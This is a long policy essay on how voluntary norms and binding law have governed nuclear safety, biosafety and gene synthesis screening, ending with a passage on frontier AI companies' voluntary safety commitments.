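On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected the fallout. Even a government that followed the guidelines might not have warned Sweden, because they were meant for neighbouring countries. Their practical test for an immediate warning was whether a plant's emergency planning zone, the area where authorities prepare to protect people, crossed a border.

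After a decision by the IAEA's board on 21 May, government experts drafted two conventions that summer, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. The agency's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force a month later and the assistance convention the following February.

| | Guidelines of January 1985 | Notification convention of September 1986 |
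|---|---|---|
| Who gives warning | Neighbouring states that choose to make an arrangement | Every party, to any state that its accident may affect |
| Which accidents | A possible or actual release that might cross a border and endanger health | A likely or actual release that may cross a border and endanger health |
| What to report | The plant, the time, the nature of the accident, the release, the weather and protective measures | Much the same, plus the known or suspected cause |
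| Accidents with nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Optional |

### What the guidelines contributed

The negotiators could build on two existing sets of guidelines, and experts had already settled which accidents mattered and what a country would need to know about them. The IAEA's record of the negotiations prints both sets alongside the working drafts, and the preamble to the assistance convention (reproduced in IAEA 2019) mentions the agency's work on guidelines. The guidelines gradually hardened into treaty law, as Marchant describes.

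But the guidelines probably explain the speed of the negotiations better than the decision to have a treaty. Governments had considered an assistance treaty twice before, and three of them had asked for a convention after Three Mile Island, but they had lacked enough willing partners. A critic of soft law could argue that the guidelines delayed the treaty by taking the place of the convention the three governments had proposed. That is possible, but the failure in the 1960s suggests that without the guidelines there may have been no agreement at all.

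The diplomat David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding statute, saw the same pattern throughout the agency's history. He writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well, and gave it a larger role when things went badly. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl contaminated farmland across Europe, which gave even governments with no reactors of their own a reason to demand rules.

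The conventions left gaps. Moser, in the volume from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, regrets that parties may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and says this is because the nuclear powers refused to accept international rules for their weapons. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommends extending the notification duty to lesser incidents. Without that change, the convention does little to help countries learn from one another's near misses.

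No one can force a government to admit to an accident, either. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French investigators traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied any accident. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia may not have owed them a warning even if one of its plants was the source. Other governments could not check whether it was, because the convention gives them no right to inspect.

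### A treaty without penalties

A treaty about how countries build and run reactors took much longer. People had suggested one since the 1960s, but governments did not agree on it until eight years after Chernobyl. They dropped an early plan to cover radioactive waste and the rest of the fuel cycle, and limited the treaty to civil power plants on land.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each party to have national hard law. That law must prohibit running a nuclear plant without a licence and provide for inspecting plants and suspending or revoking licences. Each party must also keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. If a party cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date.

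Nobody can enforce these duties against a government. Each party reports on what it has done, and the other parties question the report in confidential debates at review meetings held at least every three years. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must consult one another, but the text provides no court to settle the dispute if consultation fails. The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention", which Rautenbach and colleagues take to mean that it relies on the parties' common interest in safety. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the convention is high in obligation but low in precision and delegation, so it operates much like soft law even though it is legally binding.

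Rautenbach and colleagues think that the reviews have worked better than sceptics predicted. About three times as many delegates came to the second review meeting, in 2002, as to the first, in 1999. Many governments began to publish their reports, with the questions they had received and their answers. By March 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the treaty. Its lack of penalties may have helped, because it meant that governments risked little by joining.

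In April 2005 the parties at the third review meeting concluded that all of them were complying. This is weak evidence that the plants were safe, particularly in Japan. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's rule that regulation be separate from promotion, and the country did not set up an independent regulator until 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Peer review had failed to bring about one of the few institutional changes that the treaty clearly required. But Fukushima is also evidence against the view that licensing is enough. Japan licensed its reactors and had the legal power to stop them, yet a commission appointed by its parliament found that the regulators had been too close to the companies to use their powers properly.

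### The amendment that became a declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the convention. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the paragraph would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". Two-thirds of the parties voting at the next review meeting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

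The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and adopted the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) instead of the amendment. The declaration contains much of the amendment's substance but creates no legal duty. Its principles are meant to guide governments "as appropriate". For existing plants, it calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, which adds little because the 1994 convention already required all reasonably practicable improvements.

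Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, reported for Reuters that diplomats blamed the United States and Russia for the amendment's failure. Opponents argued that parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, which would defeat the aim of raising standards quickly. They also said that a more punitive treaty might put off countries already reluctant to submit to peer review. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* said the opponents' objection was about national sovereignty. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, thought that some governments could not have got an amendment through their parliaments and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

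The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, but the governments preparing the conference decided to proceed by consensus. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired it, warned that a split would produce a "two tiered" system. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so those with the most worrying plants could have stayed out. Wanner called the declaration a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

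The declaration had some effect on what governments report. They agreed to review one another's progress on its principles, and *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, still covers those principles. But a government can report on a principle without doing much to implement it.

In July 2014 the European Union adopted a directive with a very similar safety objective, which binds its member states and can be enforced in court by the European Commission. The content of the safety rule therefore did not determine whether governments would make it binding. The EU already had a court and a procedure for passing binding law, while the parties to the convention would have had to persuade dozens of parliaments.

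Cost probably mattered too. The 1986 conventions required governments to warn each other and cooperate on assistance, which is cheap, while the Swiss amendment would have put pressure on them to rebuild old reactors. Most of the harm from Fukushima also fell on Japan. A disaster may therefore not reliably lead to binding rules when the rules are expensive and few foreign voters were hurt.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

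American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. Every company that operates a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. It spends around two weeks watching operators work, examining equipment and talking to managers, and then reports its findings to the chief executive of the company that runs the plant. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

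INPO does not publish its plant ratings, but it found an effective way to use them. Once a year its president gathered the companies' chief executives and showed them how every plant had scored, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among his peers while they read his result.

A poor rating can also cost an operator money. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. This gives operators a financial incentive to earn good ratings, which the Price-Anderson pool does not provide because operators contribute to it in equal shares.

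In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the institute's success as surprising and calls its system "communitarian regulation". He means that the industry developed a shared morality about how to run a reactor, and that members put enough pressure on one another to enforce it. Many of INPO's early leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme and brought its strict habits with them. The book's title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, which made safety close to a weakest-link problem for them.

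The operating record partly supports Rees. The average American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980, but fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. This large improvement is hard to credit to INPO alone. The NRC was tightening its rules in the same years, and because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare with members, as King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. Companies also had their own reason to prevent unexpected shutdowns, because they lose electricity sales during them.

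### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a harder test, because its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, resisted the pressure. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but the company did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and on 31 March it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

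INPO then put much more pressure on the company. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company, calling the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and blaming the company's management. The company's chairman and its president soon left. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, two years after it closed.

INPO had seen trouble at the plant years before the NRC closed it, and its letter helped to remove executives whom a government agency might have found difficult to dislodge. Both facts favour self-regulation. But INPO's private criticism had not worked while the reactors were running and earning money, and it succeeded once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. One case cannot prove that INPO would fail without a regulator behind it, but this is the case in which a member defied INPO most openly.

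The two bodies also depend on each other in less visible ways. A company can meet the NRC's binding rule on training by having INPO accredit its training programme. INPO also contributed a section to the NRC's 2026 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold from the public some safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality makes companies more likely to be candid about their mistakes, but outsiders then have to trust that INPO is strict.

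A licence does not guarantee safety either. In 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. INPO's inspectors had missed the problem too. The power to close plants is a backstop only if the regulator is willing to use it before being certain of the danger.

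### Binding rules for nuclear security

Governments were more willing to accept binding rules when the danger was theft or sabotage. The original convention on protecting nuclear material, which opened for signature in 1980, mainly covered material in international transport. The IAEA's recommendations were the main standards for material that stayed inside a country.

In July 2004 the agency circulated amendments at the request of Austria and 24 other states, according to the IAEA's *Final Act* of the conference that followed. By January 2005, 55 states, a majority of the parties, had asked for a conference, which adopted an amendment on 8 July 2005. According to EU Monitor, the amendment's purpose is to strengthen the convention significantly. It requires parties to protect nuclear material and facilities within their borders, set up a legal framework and a responsible authority for this,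 and make sabotage of a nuclear facility a crime.

No nuclear disaster had forced them to act. Experts convened by the IAEA recommended a stronger convention in May 2001, before the attacks of 11 September made nuclear terrorism easier to imagine. A more lasting reason to act may be that thieves look for the least guarded store and can use what they steal anywhere. A country therefore gains directly when the most careless country improves its security, whereas it may feel safe from a badly run reactor on another continent. Security rules also tend to be cheaper than rebuilding a reactor, and few companies or governments want to argue publicly for weaker ones.

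The amendment still took almost eleven years to enter into force, as two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it first. It took effect on 8 May 2016, the date that the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2023) gives for Canada. When American officials argued in February 2015 that an amendment to the safety convention would stall in national parliaments, the security amendment still lacked enough ratifications. Its duties are binding, but the IAEA cannot punish a government that neglects them. Enforcement is strong only inside each country, where police and courts can act against thieves and regulators can act against careless operators.

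### Lessons for other technologies

People who know the nuclear industry have drawn different lessons from it. Rees's publisher presents communitarian regulation as a model with "important implications" for controlling other key industries. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO, but it wanted the institute to supplement government regulation. It also recommended an independent safety agency for offshore drilling.

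The commission also noted that the nuclear operators were unusual. In the 1980s most were electricity companies with regional monopolies. They had similar plants, could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers, and lost nothing by telling one another about a better valve or a dangerous procedure. Oil companies, by contrast, compete for the same fields and guard their methods. Frontier AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect, and no American agency can stop them by withdrawing a licence.

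Rautenbach and colleagues' comparison with ships and aeroplanes suggests a different reason for binding rules. Countries accepted such rules early for ships and aeroplanes, which cross borders, and accepted them for reactors after fallout had crossed borders. By that reasoning, the case for international rules is stronger for a technology that people can copy to another country in minutes than it ever was for reactors. This supports a treaty but doesn't show that the treaty would be strict. Even after Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments with reactors just across their borders agreed only to review one another's reports.

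## Biosafety: from the Asilomar guidelines to gene synthesis screening

Biologists have relied on soft law more than nuclear engineers have, even though dangerous biological research is harder for governments to locate than power reactors. A reactor takes years and billions of dollars to build, while the research needs only a well-equipped laboratory, and the world has thousands of those. Advocates of soft law often cite biologists as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

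### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer reported a much simpler way to move genes into bacteria, which would soon allow many laboratories to do such work.

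In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, and they admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risks that worried them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

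About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February to decide how to end the pause. They ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched each rank with precautions. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, chiefly the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They agreed that nobody should attempt the most dangerous experiments with the containment then available.

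The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines are hard to classify as soft or hard law. Congress never enacted them, but a university that accepted NIH money had to follow them or risk losing the money. NIH (2026) still describes them as a "term and condition of award". In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and lost several research grants.

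The evidence was soon reassuring. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that researchers could not easily turn the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ, even by accident. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported almost no infections. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, which is why Morone and Woodhouse treat the case as a model of cautious trial and error.

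### Success or luck

Considerable evidence supports the view that Asilomar was a success for soft law. Scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt and had detailed rules within two years. They dropped most of those rules when they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 precautions into law, laboratories might have had to follow them long after the evidence had changed.

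The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the Asilomar guidelines worked, because the risk proved to be small. Weakened bacteria with a few foreign genes would probably not have caused an epidemic even without rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been needless.

Britain's record makes it even harder to credit soft law with preventing a disaster. From 1978, British law required anyone planning genetic manipulation, in public or private work, to notify the authorities first, and neither country had a disaster. The European Union later chose binding law too. *Synthesise This* (Hamlyn, 2022) describes the EU's two main directives, one on the contained use of modified micro-organisms and the other on releasing modified organisms into the environment. Hamlyn thinks these laws focus too narrowly on assessing risks, and would combine them with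 softer ways of steering research at an earlier stage. She adds that the soft mechanisms used so far have "profound weaknesses" of their own.

The pause is better evidence for soft law than the guidelines are, because it worked without any sanction. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all of them depended on public money and on the good opinion of the people who had signed the letter. The delay was also short, and hardly anyone in 1974 expected to make a fortune from gene splicing.

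That last condition no longer held by the time the guidelines appeared. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the new methods, had started two months earlier. The guidelines did not bind firms that took no NIH money, so NIH invited them to register their projects and comply voluntarily. Many did. They also had reason to think that Congress might legislate if they behaved badly, and they would need government approval to sell a drug. In February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, passed an ordinance that made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Biotechnology companies still settled there, although they might have accepted much stricter rules to be near the two universities.

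The guidelines also did not reach a far more dangerous group, the Soviet scientists developing biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet government was then building up Biopreparat, an organisation that employed thousands of people to develop such weapons and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. This plainly breached hard law, because the Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons and came into force a month after Asilomar. But the treaty had no inspectors, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Without enforcement, the binding rule did no more to stop a determined government than a voluntary one would have.

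### The select agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, obtained three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier by misrepresenting himself. Americans could legally own the bacteria throughout the 1990s, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories.

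In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress then extended the rules on transferring select agents to cover possessing them as well. A laboratory that holds these agents must now register with the government and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. A person who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the rules apply to private companies and individuals as well as to universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls this programme a "partial exception" to the country's lack of a general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties.

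Legislators regulated pathogens, but not gene splicing, because they were worried about crime. A code of conduct can influence a scientist who wants the respect of colleagues, but not someone who wants to kill people. The rules were also fairly cheap, since only a few hundred institutions wanted to keep the listed agents, and legislators could specify exactly what they were regulating. For similar reasons, governments accepted binding rules on nuclear theft more readily than on reactor safety.

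The select agent programme has enforcement powers, but they depend on somebody discovering a breach. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university broke the law by not reporting the infection. The government learned of it only in 2007, after a small campaign group requested the university's records. Officials then stopped all of the university's work on select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Under voluntary reporting, the university would have had even less reason to disclose the infection.

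The rules are weaker against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters. He died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access to anthrax through his job. The rules also centre on a list, so they offer little protection against dangerous organisms that nobody has yet thought to list.

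### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. Supporters say that it shows which wild viruses to watch and helps scientists design vaccines. Critics say that a modified virus could escape from the lab and start a pandemic.

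Flu researchers first tried a voluntary pause, as Berg had. They announced it in January 2012 for sixty days and extended it to a year, and then most of them went back to work. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

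The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to send proposals of this kind to a review panel. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, critics complain that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead. They also say that the government kept funding gain-of-function research on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed it. NIH officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition. Whoever is right, the system had a weakness, because researchers and the agency that funded them decided which projects to refer to the panel, and both had an interest in continuing the work.

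A stricter policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, however, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had judged the 2024 policy, describe it as "quickly rescinded".

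The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. To fall under the ban, a project must meet two conditions:

1. It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to defeat a vaccine or treatment, or bringing back an extinct one.
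2. It could do serious damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

Work that could lead to one of these outcomes may still receive funding if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. Baer (2026), in a law firm analysis titled *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, points out that much now depends on how scientists distinguish a "substantial risk" from mere potential in each case. A list of pathogens is easier to apply, but it misses anything unlisted.

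The government has also answered the complaint that researchers could classify their own projects as harmless. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they declare that it does not. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who defraud it. These penalties may deter a large university more than many fines would.

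Officials had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The suspension the president ordered in 2025 stays in force until the new system is ready.

Some microbiologists think the ban is dangerous. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Specialists interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the country would be less ready for the next outbreak. The objection that restraint can also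 do irreversible harm carries some weight here because nobody can say in advance which experiment would have led to a vaccine. But its strength depends on how much researchers can learn only from the banned experiments, and virologists disagree about that.

The 2026 policy replaced four earlier ones, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Advocates of soft law value rules that governments can change quickly, but such rules can change in response to the news as easily as to evidence. NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines because experiments had shown that they were stricter than necessary. The later policy changes followed laboratory accidents, the argument over the origin of Covid-19 and a change of president, and between changes the government learned rather little about how risky the experiments were.

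### Work without public money

The new policy, like the four it replaced, depends on federal funding. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that it needs further legislation to stop such research by every American organisation. A committee of officials will consider what to do about privately funded work. Meanwhile, the government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent safeguards, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later. The warning gives no incentive to companies that never want a federal grant.

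The gap is narrower than it first appears because, as Baer explains, an institution that takes any federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous research on its premises that others fund, and report it every year. This rule covers most American universities, but not a start-up with private investors or a rich individual with a laboratory.

In 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, from manufactured DNA. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work because it wanted a better vaccine. Horsepox is not thought to be dangerous to people, but critics objected that the project made it easier to recreate smallpox. If Tonix had done the same work in its own American laboratory without federal money, no funding condition would have required a review.

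The other case involved no research. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical tests, with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of diseases including malaria and tuberculosis. The federal government had not known it existed. Investigators found no select agents, so the strictest American rules on pathogens did not apply.

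NIH is now replacing the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. The draft announced in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover every organism or toxin that might harm people, whereas the current guidelines cover only work with altered or synthetic genetic material. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, so the new rules would still not cover the private laboratories that the 1976 guidelines left out.

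### Why DNA companies screen their orders

Scientists have known for more than twenty years that they can rebuild a virus from manufactured DNA. Most buy the DNA from specialist companies, which make any sequence a customer orders. These companies are therefore well placed to stop someone who should not have a dangerous pathogen from obtaining one.

In gene synthesis screening, a company compares each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to fill it. Leading firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

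Gene synthesis firms screen orders for much the same reasons that AI companies keep voluntary commitments. Supplying the material for an attack would ruin a company, and governments would probably impose harsh rules on the other firms. But screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack, an executive at a firm that screens, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

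The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure is of limited comfort because dangerous orders are not spread evenly across suppliers. A person who wants to avoid screening can look for a supplier that doesn't do it, which makes this a severe weakest-link risk. Screening by the other suppliers mostly makes the search longer, which still helps because a clumsy or impatient criminal may give up or attract attention.

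Members of a voluntary scheme also cannot be sure that its procedures work. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tested had shipped orders that screening should have stopped.

### Making screening compulsory

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the voluntary American guidance became a condition of research funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened. The rule bound the buyers, so suppliers had to follow it only if they wanted those buyers' business. But suppliers certified their own compliance, which left dangerous gaps, according to *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*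 (2025) by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stricter oversight of technology.

The executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised, and the replacement was fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The policy closes several of the gaps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening software and try to get past the suppliers' checks, rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench may run only jobs that an approved screening system has cleared. Buyers who break the rules face the same loss of funding, five-year exclusion and fraud claims as researchers who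 break the gain-of-function policy.

But the policy still covers only people who take federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen. A later president could also change the policy, and NIST can do its part only if Congress funds it.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status |
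|---|---|---|
| American policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All sellers in the American market | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026, not enacted |
| British screening guidance | Nobody | Published in October 2024 |
| European Biotech Act | Sellers in the European Union | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025; needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states |

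NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, one from each chamber, early in its next session. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar rules for that state, but Gammack would prefer a national law because customers could easily order from somewhere else.

Companies that might be expected to resist such a law are asking for one. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed an open letter to Congress in June 2026 in favour of compulsory screening and record-keeping. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too. They argued that AI was eroding the barrier of expertise that had kept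 most people from making biological weapons. The manufacturers' support is more telling than that of the AI companies, which would bear little of the cost. But the manufacturers also have a commercial motive, because a law would impose on their rivals a cost that they already pay.

That motive is not sinister, but it means legislators should be careful about who writes the details. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the main risks. Hopkins also stresses that rules have to keep up with technology. Most screening systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI may help people design harmful ones that don't. A statute that fixed today's screening method would become outdated. Legislators could instead require every supplier to pass whatever test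 NIST currently sets, so that the duty is binding but experts can revise the standard.

National laws leave open how to deal with foreign suppliers. Hopkins suggests that requiring foreign firms to screen if they want American customers could solve much of this problem. But the firms least interested in screening may be content to sell elsewhere.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and of DNA.

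In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that infect bacteria. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, might escape both. It could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with few natural enemies, and nobody would have a way to remove it. The group thought building one was at least a decade away. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up.

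The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. The Asilomar participants, by contrast, had asked for careful trials. NIH could settle the fears of 1974 by putting a mouse virus into weakened bacteria, because an escape would have done little harm. Fully testing a mirror bacterium would require making an organism that might be catastrophic. Researchers can learn something from its separate parts, but perhaps not enough.

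Its proposals fall between norms and law. The scientists recommended that research aimed at making mirror bacteria should "not be permitted", which sounds like a call for prohibition, but they did not draft a statute or say which authority should forbid it. They were more definite in asking funders not to pay for such work. The American government now refuses to fund it under a July 2026 policy that counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. As with bird flu, the ban does not cover privately funded research.

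The value of waiting is unusually clear here because chemists can make mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. Deciding how early to stop is harder. A mirror ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Adamala and her colleagues wanted to allow work on mirror molecules, and biologists still disagree about which steps should be off limits.

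For now a norm may be enough, since few laboratories could make serious progress and none is close to succeeding. It will be less reliable if dozens of laboratories become able to do the work, because one laboratory's refusal to follow it could then cause irreversible harm. Collingridge's warning about entrenchment suggests legislating before then. A prohibition passed today would put no company out of business, and it would be much harder to pass once an industry depended on the last few steps before a mirror cell.

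## Frontier AI: how voluntary safety commitments have held up

A norm against making mirror bacteria is easy to keep as long as nobody knows how to make them, but frontier AI developers have had to keep their safety commitments while selling models and competing to build better ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI. It treats the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that in practice governs the most capable systems, and rates their design the weakest of the six. For about two years after the first commitments, American developers faced few other rules written for frontier AI. California and the European Union now require some of the same precautions by law.

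### What the companies promised the White House

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). By the end of July those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

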